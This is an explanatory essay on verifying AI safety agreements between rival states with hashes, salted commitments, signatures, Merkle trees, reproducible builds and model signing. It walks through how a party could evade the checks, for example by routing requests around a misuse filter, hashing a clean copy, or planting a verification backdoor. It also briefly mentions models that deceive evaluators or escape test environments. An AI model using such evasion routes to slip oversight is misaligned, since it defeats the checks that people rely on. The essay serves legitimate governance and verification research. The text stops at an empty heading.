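# Verifying AI safety commitments through shared architecture and cryptographic hashes of system state

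## What these checks claim to do, and the cryptography they use

In AI governance, verification means gathering evidence about whether a government or company is keeping a promise about its AI systems. The term comes from arms control. Computer scientists instead use it to mean showing that a program behaves as its designers intended. Verification is difficult for AI because the best evidence is usually secret. A developer who opens a model to inspectors exposes its weights, the numbers that training produces and that the model's abilities depend on. A state that opens its data centers shows an adversary where to attack them.

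Some proposals try to get around this with cryptography. The parties adopt a shared architecture, meaning a common design, interface or component on which the same check works for everybody. Each party then publishes hashes, or short fingerprints, of its system state, which includes the weights, code, configuration and memory contents that determine what the system does at a given moment. The hashes go in a ledger, a record whose past entries nobody can alter without detection. A rival can compare the hashes without seeing the underlying data. If this works, two parties who disagree about nearly everything, including what an AI system should value, could still confirm that a particular safety mechanism is running.

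### Two states and a filter

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each operate a frontier model, and each promises the other that every request to its model passes through an agreed misuse filter. The filter is a smaller program that reads a request and blocks it if it asks for help with, say, making a nerve agent. Each model has 1 TB of weights and serves 10 million requests a day, or about 116 a second. Neither state will show the other its model. (The states are invented, and the numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy.)

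A knows whether it is keeping the promise, but B doesn't and has good reason to doubt A's word. In *AI Verification*, an essay on how states such as the US and China might check compliance with an AI treaty, Harack (2026) distinguishes the prover, which runs the system and claims to follow the rules, from the verifier, which wants to check that claim. Since the promise here is mutual, A and B are each both prover and verifier.

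The verifier also has secrets to keep. If B wants to test A's filter on questions about biological weapons, the test contains dangerous knowledge, and if A could read it in advance, A could tune the filter to pass that test and little else. Inspectors, the traditional solution, would remember what they saw. Harack prefers to check by code, because both sides can read every byte of it and make sure that it passes on only the agreed result. He thinks existing commercial hardware is probably good enough for this when the secrets are of low or medium sensitivity, but he would not rely on it against a great power that tried hard to break it.

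### Hash functions

A hash function, $H:\{0,1\}^*\to\{0,1\}^n$, takes an input of any length and returns an output of fixed length, called the hash or digest. The same input always gives the same output. For SHA-256, a widely used hash function, $n=256$, and people usually write the hash as 64 hexadecimal characters. A's 1 TB of weights would have a 32-byte hash. Dang's *Secure Hash Standard*, written for the US standards agency NIST, gives the purpose of a digest as detecting whether a message has changed since the digest was taken.

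A toy file makes the behavior plain. IBM's *Cryptographic hash functions*, a tutorial, starts from the single line "Buy 10000 shares of WXYZ stock now!" and then changes the W to a V. The two SHA-256 digests are:

```
6e0e6261b7131bd80ffdb2a4d42f9d042636350e45e184b92fcbcc9646eaf1e7
6b0abb368c3a1730f935b68105e3f3ae7fd43d7e786d3ed3503dbb45c74ada46
```

They differ in 57 of 64 positions. Two random strings of this kind would differ in 60 on average, so nobody could tell from the digests alone that the inputs were nearly identical. Cryptographers call this the avalanche effect. Because of it, B can use a hash to detect even a tiny change, but not to learn what changed or how much. B sees a completely new hash whether A fixes a typo in a comment in the filter's code or removes most of the filter, and can't tell which happened.

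There are infinitely many possible files and only $2^{256}$ possible hashes, so some different files share a hash. The security claim is that nobody can feasibly find them. Preimage resistance means that, given a hash, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces it. For a good function, the best attack is guessing, which takes around $2^{256}$ tries for SHA-256. This keeps A's data hidden when A publishes a hash of it, unless the data is easy to guess. Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same hash. Finding a collision is easier than finding a preimage, because $k$ files make about $k^2/2$ pairs and each pair matches with probability $2^{-256}$, so matches begin to appear when $k$ is around $2^{128}$. NIST rates SHA-256 at 256 bits of strength against preimages and 128 bits against collisions. A machine that computed $10^{21}$ hashes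 a second would need about 11 billion years to compute $2^{128}$ of them.

A could cheat by replacing the approved filter with a bad one that has the same hash. If someone else wrote the approved filter, A would have to match the hash of that particular file, which is nearly as hard as finding a preimage. Cryptographers call resistance to this attack second-preimage resistance. NIST's formula reduces this strength for long files, but about 222 bits remain even for a file as long as the 1 TB of weights. However, A may well have written some or all of the approved filter. A could then construct a good filter and a bad one together so that their hashes match, submit the good one, and run the bad one. This requires only a collision, so the relevant figure for B is 128 bits.

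Hash functions sometimes fail. NIST's table now rates SHA-1, once a standard choice, below 80 bits against collisions, and IBM advises against it for new systems. SHA-256 looks much stronger. It runs for 64 steps, and attackers measure their progress by how many steps they can break. *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (2026), a November preprint, reaches about 20 steps. Its bibliography also lists a 2024 result by Li, Liu and Wang that reaches 39 steps for collisions, under a relaxed rule that lets the attacker choose the function's internal starting value. Quantum computers would help an attacker somewhat. According to IBM, they would reduce the work of finding a SHA-256 preimage to about $2^{128}$. Finding a collision would take roughly $2^{2n/5}$ for an $n$-bit hash, or about $2^{102}$ for SHA-256, unless somebody builds a kind of quantum memory that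 doesn't yet exist. Confidence in SHA-256 rests on this track record, because nobody has proved that any hash function in practical use resists collisions.

### Commitments and salts

A cryptographic commitment is a published value that fixes hidden data now so that somebody can check it later. The simplest kind needs only a hash function. A takes the data $m$, picks a long random number $r$ called a salt, and publishes

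$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

where $\|$ means joining two strings end to end. Later A "opens" the commitment by handing over $r$ and $m$, and B recomputes the hash. A cannot open $c$ to some other data without finding a collision, and B cannot work out $m$ from $c$ alone.

The salt matters when someone could guess the hidden data. On November 29, 2026, Charles Hoskinson, who said that Anthropic had briefed him on an unreleased cryptography paper, posted an unsalted hash of the paper's title. Somebody had reversed it by 7:10 the next morning, according to the timeline in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*. This doesn't require breaking the hash function, because a title is a short string of likely words and anyone can hash candidate titles until one matches.

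If A published a plain hash of each request, B could hash a long list of likely questions and identify a good part of the traffic, because many requests are short and predictable. B couldn't guess A's weights this way, since they are 1 TB of numbers, but a plain hash of them would still let B confirm that a stolen copy is genuine or notice that two data centers run the same model. So A will want to use a fresh salt for every item it wants to hide. B then can't check whether a salted hash matches an approved one, so it makes sense to use a plain hash for the filter, whose code both sides know, and salted commitments for the secrets.

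A commitment binds A to whatever data A put into it, even if the data is false. If A commits to a false log of the day's requests, B can later verify with high confidence that the log hasn't changed, but B can't use the commitment to detect that the log is false.

### Signatures

Anyone can compute a hash, so a digital signature is needed to show who issued it. Party A generates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. To sign a message, A hashes it and combines the hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly produce it without the private key. When party B receives a signed hash, B knows that the holder of A's private key issued it, and A will find it hard to deny this later. If the private key is stored inside a chip, the machine can sign a report of the software it has loaded, which is called attestation.

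Signatures look shakier than hashes at the end of 2026. Many everyday signatures rely on elliptic curves, where finding the private key from the public key requires solving the discrete logarithm, a hard mathematical problem. On the common curve P-256, the best general method took about $2^{128}$ operations. In late October, Akshima, Kiltz and colleagues in Bochum posted a preprint that claims a faster one. *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, a Slovak-language news brief from Root.cz, gives its expected running time as $2^{O(b/(\log b)^{1/4})}$ for a curve over a $b$-bit prime field. For $b=256$, with logarithms to base 2, the fraction is about 152, but the $O$ allows for an unknown multiplier, so the formula doesn't settle whether P-256 has become easier to break in practice. The preprint has not been peer reviewed and gives no concrete cost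 for P-256, and nobody has publicly recovered a key.

Large organizations are acting anyway. In Mowshowitz's timeline, the US National Security Agency issued an advisory on December 2, and Google and Mozilla announced the next day that they would migrate away from P-256. He thinks "cracked" is the wrong word for what has happened, which seems right on the public evidence. But even a suspicion of forgery is a problem for A and B, because a third country could fake a report from A, and A could respond to being caught cheating by claiming that someone had faked its report.

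Building the signatures from hash functions too would avoid this problem. Ethereum, the blockchain network, plans to do this, and its researchers had to choose a hash function that would protect the network for decades. They compared five and recommended Keccak-256, as The Block's *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'* (2026) reports. They turned down BLAKE3, which is faster to prove, because cryptographers have studied it less and its seven-round structure leaves a thinner security margin. The parties to a treaty have the same reasons to prefer the conservative choice. They also face a political problem, since A may not want to rely on a standard from B's government. The two could publish two hashes of everything, one under each side's preferred function, and a cheater would then need a pair of files that collide under both.

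### Merkle trees

A handles 10 million requests a day. Suppose it records each one with the filter's verdict. If A hashed the whole day's log as a single file, B would need all 10 million records to check any one of them. A Merkle tree avoids this. A hashes each record separately, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the process with the results until a single hash, the root, is left. By publishing the 32-byte root, A commits itself to every record and to their order.

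Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, a specification for public logs of website certificates, work through a tree with seven records, d0 to d6. To show that d3 is in the tree, the keeper of the log hands over d3 and just three hashes. The first, c, is the hash of the neighboring record d2. The second, g, covers d0 and d1 together, and the last, l, covers d4 to d6. The checker then computes:

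```
d    = H(d3)
h    = H(c || d)
k    = H(g || h)
root = H(k || l)
```

If the result equals the published root, d3 was in the log when the keeper published the root. The checker has learned almost nothing about the other six records, provided they are salted. The real specification also uses different leading bytes for records and pairs, so that nobody can pass off a hash from the middle of the tree as a record.

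The proof grows slowly with the size of the log. For A's 10 million records it takes at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes, because $2^{24}$ is the first power of two above 10 million. B could ask for a thousand records at random and receive less than a megabyte of proof. But these proofs give B no assurance about requests that A never logged. A could send its intelligence service's requests around the filter and leave them out of the log, and every proof would still verify.

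### From inspected drones to hardcoded constitutions

The idea of using hashes to police AI agreements goes back at least to February 2021. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, an issue brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), was concerned with machines such as military drones and with a narrow question: does the machine contain AI, and could that AI control a function, such as firing, that a treaty reserves for humans? Inspectors might establish this on the day of a visit. But the owner could change the software as soon as they left. So Mittelsteadt proposed that inspectors hash the code they had just read, take the hash home, and hash the code again on later visits. If the hashes differ, someone has altered the code. He also imagined a "hashing device", fitted to the machine, that would do this from time to time and broadcast the result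 to an observer. (He calls the device theoretical.)

The inspectors would not need to read everything. Mittelsteadt divides a machine into verification zones, which the owner opens, and quarantine zones, which stay closed and must be assumed to contain AI. On a drone, the weapon-release subsystem would be open, while fuel management could stay closed. A checkpoint between the zones controls which instructions get through. This carries over to A and B fairly well. The filter, and the gateway that feeds requests to it, would be open to B, and the model behind them would be closed. But a drone is a single object that an inspector can stand next to and whose parts the owner can physically disconnect, whereas A's model is a file, and A can load a second copy on machines that have no gateway.

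Mittelsteadt expects that a state with enough will and resources could fool any of his checks. He borrows his standard from the American arms negotiator Paul Nitze, who wanted verification to catch a militarily significant violation early enough to respond to it. Mittelsteadt thinks the hash function is unlikely to be broken, since Bitcoin depends on hashing and hackers have failed to break it despite the fortune they could make. That is decent evidence that the mathematics is sound, but A doesn't need to break the hash function if it can feed the hashing device the old code while the machine runs the new code. Mittelsteadt doesn't work out how B would detect this.

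In the CSET scheme, inspectors read the code before it is hashed. A later match shows that the code hasn't changed, so their findings still apply, but those findings are only as reliable as the original inspection. Without the inspection, a match would show only that something unknown had stayed the same. Because inspectors read source code and machines run compiled code, the scheme also needs a reproducible build, a way of compiling in which everyone gets the same bits.

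Forum proposals sometimes claim much more. *LifeCore-16*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an AI "constitution" with hardcoded core principles, SHA-256 checks on them at runtime, a physical off-switch and a ledger of the system's actions. It offers this to all nations as a neutral standard that would ease an "AI Cold War". The post has little authority. It includes no test results or security analysis, and the forum's template for disclosing AI-written text is still at the top, unedited. The hope it expresses is natural, but a matching hash on a file of principles shows only that the file has not changed. It does not show that the model acts on those principles, and the system's owner can change the program that compares the hashes, along with everything else.

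A 64-character hash can justify B's belief about A's conduct only if several conditions hold, each depending on the one before. Both states must mean the same thing by "request" and by "the agreed filter". The hash must cover the right things, including the threshold at which the filter blocks and the routing that sends requests to it. It must be the hash of what is running, not of a clean copy that A keeps for visitors. A must be unable to rewrite the record once B starts asking about a particular day. The work in the record must have happened, on the inputs and with the results that A wrote down. Even if B gets a good answer every time, there remains the question of whether any of this shows that A's model is safe, or only that a filter ran.

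## Agreeing on a mechanism instead of on values

Proposals to verify AI agreements rest on an argument that rival states don't have to resolve their disagreements about what an AI system should say and whom it should obey. Rivals both want to avoid some outcomes, such as a terrorist group making a nerve agent. They can specify a mechanism that makes such an outcome less likely without agreeing on why they want it. They can also verify that the mechanism is present on a machine, because its presence is a matter of fact that doesn't depend on anyone's values.

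The argument has supporters in both China and the US. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that cooperation should come before trust, contrary to the usual advice. Dong points out that Cold War arms control used seismic monitoring, satellite images and inspections because neither side would rely on the other's good intentions. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), of Harvard's Kennedy School, similarly argues that a safety pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

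### Do the premises hold?

Decent evidence suggests that the US and China, though rivals, share some interests. In November 2024 they agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that recent Chinese guidance mentions models that deceive their evaluators, break out of test environments or improve themselves, all of which worry American developers too.

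But states with a shared interest need verification only in some cases. Suppose a state running the filter loses $c$ in business and user goodwill, avoids $s$ in harm from its own users, and spares its rival $r$ in harm. If $s>c$, both states will run the filter anyway and neither needs to check. If $c>s+r$, an agreement would leave both worse off. Verification is useful when $s<c<s+r$, because both gain if both run the filter, but each would do better still by quietly switching its own off. Wagman's article makes the same point, that restraint is rational for one side only if it has enough confidence that the other is restrained too.

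In the early 1960s the US gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized nuclear detonations. The case shows that rivals sometimes share safety technology, as *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) points out. But it is limited evidence about verification. A state that locks its own warheads protects itself, so the Americans presumably had little need to check whether the Soviets had installed the locks. There may be more need to check a misuse filter if much of its benefit goes to other countries.

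The Open Skies Treaty suggests that rivals can specify a mechanism without agreeing on why they want it. The treaty let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors whose resolution was fixed in advance. Because a resolution is a number, the parties could agree on it while disagreeing about what the flights were for. But A and B will have to argue about what "blocks requests for help with nerve agents" covers, because that requirement isn't a number.

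Whether the mechanism is present becomes a factual question only once the parties have agreed on their definitions. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt institutions that develop and use generative AI without offering it to that public. If A and B similarly defined "request" to include only requests from the public, A could comply with the wording of its promise while its own laboratories used the model without a filter. The example rules in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* avoid this gap by requiring approval even for systems that a developer uses only internally.

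The argument is weakest in its last step, from "it is a matter of fact" to "B can verify it". Whether A keeps a hidden, unfiltered copy of its model is a matter of fact, but B may have no way to find out. The obstacle here is secrecy rather than disagreement about values. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still concludes that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, some with existing hardware and others only after major investment. This supports the more modest claim that the presence of some mechanisms can be verified, though doing so may be expensive.

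### From a promise to a checkable claim

The Safe AI Forum published a paper on this problem in November 2026. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, examine how governance goals can become concrete, checkable claims. For A's filter, the conversion might go like this:

```
Goal:      A's model does not help anyone make a nerve agent.
Promise:   A misuse filter screens every request to A's model.
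Claim:     From 1 January to 31 March, on the servers in list L,
           the model accepts requests only from gateway G, and
           G enforces the verdict of filter F at threshold T.
Evidence:  Hashes of G, F, T and the routing rules;
           the root hash of each day's log.
```

B can check each line more easily than the line above it, but learns less from doing so. The promise could hold while the goal fails, because a user with a clever enough question might get past the filter. The claim could also hold while the promise fails, since A might own servers missing from list L. Negotiators will have to decide how much of the goal to give up for a claim that B can test.

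Shih and colleagues discuss three approaches to verifying such claims, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based, and regard them as complementary. In A's case, oversight would mean inspectors visiting the data center, comparing the racks with list L and interviewing the staff. Proof-based verification would use mathematics, for instance a cryptographic proof that the committed filter produced the verdicts in the log. Infrastructure-based verification would use evidence from the equipment itself, such as a chip's signed report of the gateway it has loaded. They caution that the mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

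The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes a similar range of methods, including audit trails that are hard to falsify and hardware that attests to what a developer has done. It adds protection for whistleblowers, which could help with list L because an employee who has worked on a secret server is much more likely to know about it than a hash function is to detect it. The brief also warns that developers' reports on their own systems do not replace outside checks.

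*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the highest level, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company. B would want something like this, since B has to assume that A will try to cheat, but according to the paper the top two levels are not yet feasible. The proposal is also designed for private auditors and companies, which can sue each other, rather than for rival states.

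The same paper warns that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because AI systems keep changing. It proposes that findings lapse automatically when their assumptions fail. A hash would help here, much as in Mittelsteadt's scheme. If the reported hash of filter F changes, B knows that the auditors' finding no longer applies.

### How much the two sides have to share

At a minimum, A and B could share a specification, a document that sets out what a filter must do. Bucknall and colleagues point to international standards for cryptographic modules, which let countries follow common requirements while each keeps its own secure implementation. If A and B share only a specification, A writes its own code, so B has no reference hash to compare it with and must test what the code does.

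A shared interface goes a step further by fixing how the gateway, the filter and the log exchange messages, so B's checking tools work on A's system however those parts are built. A shared component goes further still, because both sides run the same code and B can compare a reported hash with an approved one, called the reference value.

In the most extensive arrangement, A and B would share the whole stack beneath the filter, including the operating system, drivers, compilers and perhaps chips. Bucknall and colleagues think that cooperation far down the stack would help, and that trusted agreements will probably depend on making the entire stack verifiable. Otherwise, A could tamper with the operating system so that it gives the checking tool a clean copy of the filter while running a different one.

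This is demanding, however, as a comment on *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* explains for checks that replay recorded work bit for bit. A single component that behaves slightly differently on each run breaks exact replay. Much of the stack is closed vendor code, and any new version can silently undo the guarantee, so the owners must freeze everything or keep revalidating it forever. A small gateway and filter would be much easier to freeze than a stack for training models, which is a good reason to keep the shared part small.

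### Reproducible builds and bills of materials

Suppose A and B agree on a shared filter and both have read its source code. B still needs a reproducible build to check that the program on A's servers was compiled from that source.

The two sides first agree on the source code and everything else that affects the result, including the compiler version, libraries and settings. Each side then compiles the program on its own machines and hashes the result. Ordinary builds of the same code often differ because the build tools may insert details such as the time or a folder name, so engineers have to remove these details beforehand. If the hashes match, neither side's machines added anything that the other's didn't, and the hash becomes the reference value. B doesn't have to trust A's compiler, because B used its own copy. However, if both copies came from the same compromised download, both sides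 will build the same bad program and the hashes will still match.

The filter also depends on many other pieces of software. A software bill of materials lists every component with its version and hash. A's might begin like this (the entries are invented and the hashes cut short):

```
component        version   SHA-256
gateway          2.1       9c41e07a...
filter code      3.4       51fd2b88...
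filter weights   3.4       e2076c19...
threshold file   7         0b93da54...
routing rules    12        a8e6417f...
```

This is a kind of manifest, a list of components and hashes that the prover, A, declares. A can hash the whole list to get one short identity for the system. If that identity changes, B can use the list to find which entry changed, but B can't detect changes to components that A left out.

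Developers of frontier models don't usually supply anything like this. A company can change the model behind the name "Model 4.5" overnight, and its customers have no build identity to compare. Outsiders reading the company's safety report can't confirm that the tested system is the one on sale, or that the published transcripts are complete.

A developer could close much of this gap in three steps. First, it would put an identity hash in the name of every model snapshot it deploys and make the model's computation repeatable, so that a later replay gives the same answers. Second, it would run the safety tests inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip meant to prevent even the machine's owner from interfering, and save the full transcripts, the input hashes and the signed attestation. Third, it would place the model in escrow and promise in advance when to release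 it, for instance once public models exceed it on every risk the developer tracks. Anyone could then hash the released file and check the result against the hash in the snapshot's name. Before the release, zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a statement about hidden data without revealing anything else about it, could show that the committed model produced particular outputs.

The escrow looks like the hardest part for rival states. A and B would need a custodian they both trust with 1 TB of A's secrets, and B might still learn something from A's old weights about how A builds models. The release could also come years after a violation, which is too late by Nitze's standard to serve as the main check, although the prospect of eventual exposure might deter some cheating.

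Trained weights pose a further difficulty, because B can rebuild a program from its source but can't rebuild A's weights without A's training data and an enormous amount of computing. The hash identifies the weights but doesn't tie them to anything a person can read. If the filter is a trained model, as the line for filter weights suggests, A and B would have to train it together or accept weights that they can test but not really inspect.

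### One common filter, or a common socket

A and B could run exactly the same filter. Verification would then be simple, because every server on both sides should report the same hash. But the two states would also share every flaw, so a wording that gets past the filter in A would immediately work in B. Each government would also know the other's defenses in full, including their gaps. Updates would be slow, since both sides must review each patch, rebuild the program and approve a new hash. If the review takes 30 days, A will handle 300 million requests in that time with a filter that both governments know is broken. They could allow emergency patches before approval, but A could then deploy any change early by calling it an emergency.

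The alternative is a common gateway into which each state loads its own policy file. The gateway checks every request against the policy, enforces the verdict and logs it. State A can patch its policy in an hour and keep the contents secret behind a salted commitment. State B can confirm that the gateway is running and that A hasn't swapped the policy without notice. But a policy that blocks nothing would pass both checks. To rule this out, B would need to test the policy against a set of dangerous requests, and the two states would again be arguing about what belongs in the set.

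Combining the two designs looks better than either. Let $F$ be the set of requests that a common filter blocks and $P_A$ the set that A's private policy blocks. If the gateway refuses a request whenever either one objects, it blocks

$$F\cup P_A\supseteq F.$$

A's private policy $P_A$ can only add to the common minimum, so B can ignore it and check only the common filter $F$ and the rule that combines the verdicts. The common filter must receive the user's original request, because if A's policy could edit requests first, A could use it to disguise dangerous ones. Sharing still has drawbacks, but they apply only to $F$, so both states have a reason to keep it small.

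### Where the values come back

The choice of what goes into $F$ can quickly become political, as Chinese regulation shows. Article 4 of the Interim Measures requires generative AI services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values". In a single passage, it prohibits content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system, harms the nation's image, or advocates terrorism. A related draft standard on training data, translated by CSET, puts violations of socialist core values first in its list of risks. An American government could accept the prohibition on advocating terrorism but would reject much of the rest. The combined design lets China keep the rest in its private policy, so this disagreement need not prevent an agreement.

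Thresholds are harder to move into a private file. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a Chinese national standard, requires that at least 90 percent of a model's sampled output contain none of 31 types of risk. It also requires providers to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and to answer all others. The requirement to answer all other questions is a judgment about the harm of refusing too much.

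A and B would have to make a similar judgment about weapons. Suppose 1,000 of A's 10 million daily requests really do seek help with a nerve agent. A lenient threshold might catch 990 of them and wrongly block 0.1% of the other requests, about 10,000 a day. A strict one might catch 999 and wrongly block 1%, or about 100,000. Is it worth refusing another 90,000 students, farmers and chemists a day to stop nine more dangerous requests? The answer depends on how bad the nine are and how much the refused work is worth, and no hash will settle it. (The rates are invented, but any filter that scores requests faces a trade-off of this kind.)

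The parties may also want a test that a model must pass before anyone deploys it. *A system overview* suggests a standardized suite of evaluations, which raises the question of who would write it. In Dong's account, Beijing can't separate an evaluation system built around US companies' closed models from those companies' interests, while Washington is little reassured by a safety pledge that no outsider can verify. Dong also complains that American terms such as "safety case", meaning a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, have also served as tools of industrial policy. Dong favors verification but accepts that even with it, red lines, the origins of test data and the choice of which capabilities to restrain will all stay politically contentious.

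American officials have given Beijing some grounds for suspicion. In an interview with CNBC (2026) on May 14, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described talks with China on a narrow shared interest, a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Later in the interview, he said that the US would put "U.S. values on this, and then roll those out to the world". Although he said this in a television interview and not in a negotiating text, a Chinese official reading a draft specification would probably remember it.

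A rule with no political content can still favor one side. If it stops everyone at the same point, it benefits whoever is ahead the most. Zhao points out that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, paired his proposal to pace the development of frontier AI with measures to preserve the American lead, including blocking chip sales to China. Zhao expects Beijing to weigh the competitive effects of such a proposal along with its safety benefits.

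The right to change the reference value may matter more than anything in the first version. If A can approve a new hash alone, it can replace the filter with an empty program and pass every later check. If both must approve, B can veto A's security patches and demand something in return for its consent. A joint technical body could decide, but then both states will try to control it. Bucknall and colleagues note that governments and companies already tend to use international standard-setting to advance their interests, although they think the most influential bodies still function well.

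### Is a narrow overlap enough?

One reply is to shrink $F$ until no disagreements remain. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, want the US to look for common ground with China on keeping AI models from helping bad actors acquire biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Neither side seems to have a political doctrine that requires helping a terrorist make a nerve agent, so this reply mostly answers the objection from values for weapons of mass destruction. It works less well for cyberattacks, because finding a software flaw is the same task whether the user wants to exploit it or repair it, and governments do both.

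However, shrinking the list makes the secrecy problem worse. Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of cooperation by asking whether each would advance dangerous capabilities generally, help a rival in particular, expose sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to do harm. They judged research on verification methods and common protocols easier to cooperate on than shared infrastructure or joint model evaluations. They warn that tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities involve sensitive national security information. To write a good nerve-agent filter, A's experts must explain which questions are dangerous and why, and B can learn a good deal about what A knows from that explanation.

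The study offers expert judgment rather than experimental results, and it concerns joint research rather than a filter that both states depend on every day. Its classification is also only partly favorable to A and B. Methods for checking the filter belong to the easier group, but systems that monitor and control AI models, which would include the filter itself, count as infrastructure.

Another danger of joint work is that A could hide a flaw in the mechanism and later use it to feign compliance. Bucknall and colleagues call this a verification backdoor, and suggest developing such tools in the open and paying generous rewards to people who find bugs. Open development seems right for the gateway, which contains nothing secret, but it would be dangerous for the rules that recognize nerve-agent requests, because anyone could study them for gaps. A and B could make the gateway public and have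 a few cleared experts from both sides examine a small set of weapons rules in private. Bucknall and colleagues mention early demonstrations of secure environments that keep test data private during an evaluation. Such environments might reduce how much the experts have to show each other.

A narrow agreement would also have to deal with open weights. MacCarthy and Schonander cite an evaluation in which Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, refused requests to make bioweapons less reliably than American models did. A filter at the gateway protects only the copies behind it. Zhao notes that developers have limited power to control or withdraw a model once other people have downloaded it. If A published its weights, its own servers could pass every check while anyone with enough hardware ran the same model without the filter. A and B would therefore need a rule on releasing weights, which would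 affect their companies' business as much as their safety.

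## Taking a hash of an AI system

Once A and B have agreed on a filter and a gateway, they must still decide which bytes A will hash, and every choice misses some changes. The 1 TB of weights is by far the largest part of A's system, but the filter is a separate program, so A could delete it without changing a hash of the weights. If A hashed only the filter, A could send requests around the filter without changing the hash.

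| What A hashes | Changes B can detect | Changes B would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Any retraining or replacement of the model | Anything outside the model, including removal of the filter |
| Inference code, the program that runs the model | A new version or an extra function | Different settings that the code reads when it starts |
| Filter code and filter weights | A weakened or retrained filter | A laxer threshold, or a route that avoids the filter |
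| System prompt, the standing instructions that A puts before each request | Any rewording | Further instructions that A adds to particular requests |
| Configuration, including the threshold and routing | A new threshold or route | Settings that come from outside the listed files |
| Tool permissions, the list of actions the model may take | A newly permitted tool, such as web access | A change in the tool itself |
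| Live memory | Whatever differs at that moment | Anything before or after |

The rows B needs depend on the promise. The promise about the filter mostly concerns the gateway, the filter, the threshold and the routing. Tool permissions would matter more if A had also promised that its model can't order chemicals online.

### One root for the whole system

A can extend its bill of materials for the filter into a manifest for the whole system. It gives plain hashes for the parts whose contents B knows and salted ones for the parts it keeps secret. (The entries are invented and the hashes cut short.)

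```
entry              version   hash          type
gateway            2.1       9c41e07a...   plain
filter code        3.4       51fd2b88...   plain
filter weights     3.4       e2076c19...   plain
threshold file     7         0b93da54...   plain
routing rules      12        a8e6417f...   plain
serving settings   18        174fa2be...   plain
tool permissions   9         6e93c1d8...   plain
inference code     5.0       c7125e9d...   salted
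model weights      5.0       3ad8f460...   salted
system prompt      31        f40b6a27...   salted
```

To combine these entries, A turns each line into a leaf of a Merkle tree,

$$\text{leaf}_i = H(\text{name}_i \,\|\, \text{version}_i \,\|\, h_i),$$

where $h_i$ is the hash in the third column. It then joins the leaves in pairs until one root is left. The name has to go into the leaf because A could otherwise pass off one component's hash as another's. Ten leaves need four levels, so A can prove that a line belongs to the root with at most four hashes, or 128 bytes. This lets A show B the lines about the filter and keep the rest hidden. B will still notice a change in a hidden line, because any change alters the root, but B won't know which hidden line it was.

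The line for the model weights is itself the root of a much larger tree. Suppose A cuts its 1 TB of weights into pieces of 16 MB:

$$\frac{10^{12}\text{ bytes}}{16\times10^{6}\text{ bytes}} = 62{,}500 \text{ pieces}, \qquad 2^{15} < 62{,}500 < 2^{16}.$$

The tree is therefore 16 levels deep, and a proof that one piece belongs to the root takes 16 hashes of 32 bytes, or 512 bytes. Linking the piece to the root of the whole system takes up to four more hashes, bringing the total to at most 640 bytes. Smaller pieces would add little overhead. Pieces of 1 MB would give the tree a million leaves and 20 levels, and A would expose only a sixteenth as much of its model whenever it opened a piece.

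These proofs are useful when a checker can access only part of the model, such as the part on one chip. However, a valid proof for one piece gives B no information about the other 62,499. If A has altered a single piece and B checks 100 at random, B has a 0.16% chance of finding it. When B can access the whole file, it's better to hash all of it.

### Model signing

Companies already sign manifests like this one, mainly for models they publish for download. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body for open-source software security, set out a common format in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists every file in a model's bundle with its hash. The bundle can include weights, configuration files, datasets and the tokenizer, which cuts text into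 the units the model reads. One signature covers the whole list, so altering or removing any entry invalidates the signature.

According to the documentation of *model-signing 1.1.1*, the software library for the format, a user who downloads the model runs a program that checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed list. In an early benchmark by Sigstore, the open-source signing project behind the library, a 14 GB model took 2.1 seconds to sign and 1.8 seconds to verify. At that rate, A could sign its 1 TB in about two and a half minutes.

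NVIDIA uses the format to sign models just before publishing them in NGC, its online catalog, and IBM has released signatures in the same format for its Granite models. Maruseac and colleagues credit contributors at Google, Intel, Meta, Microsoft and Red Hat.

But model signing addresses a different threat from the one B faces. OpenSSF explains that the team that trains a model is usually not the team that deploys it, so the second team wants to know that nobody tampered with the files on the way. That team trusts the publisher, but B is worried about the publisher itself, which is A. A can sign a bad model, and a signature made before publication is no evidence of what A runs on its own servers.

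OpenSSF and its partners plan to add signed details about training data, hardware and compliance. A signed label stating that A's system complied with the treaty would bind A to that claim but wouldn't show that it was true. The list format is the useful part for A and B, who could both adopt it and extend it to cover the gateway, the routing and the other components.

### What the list leaves out

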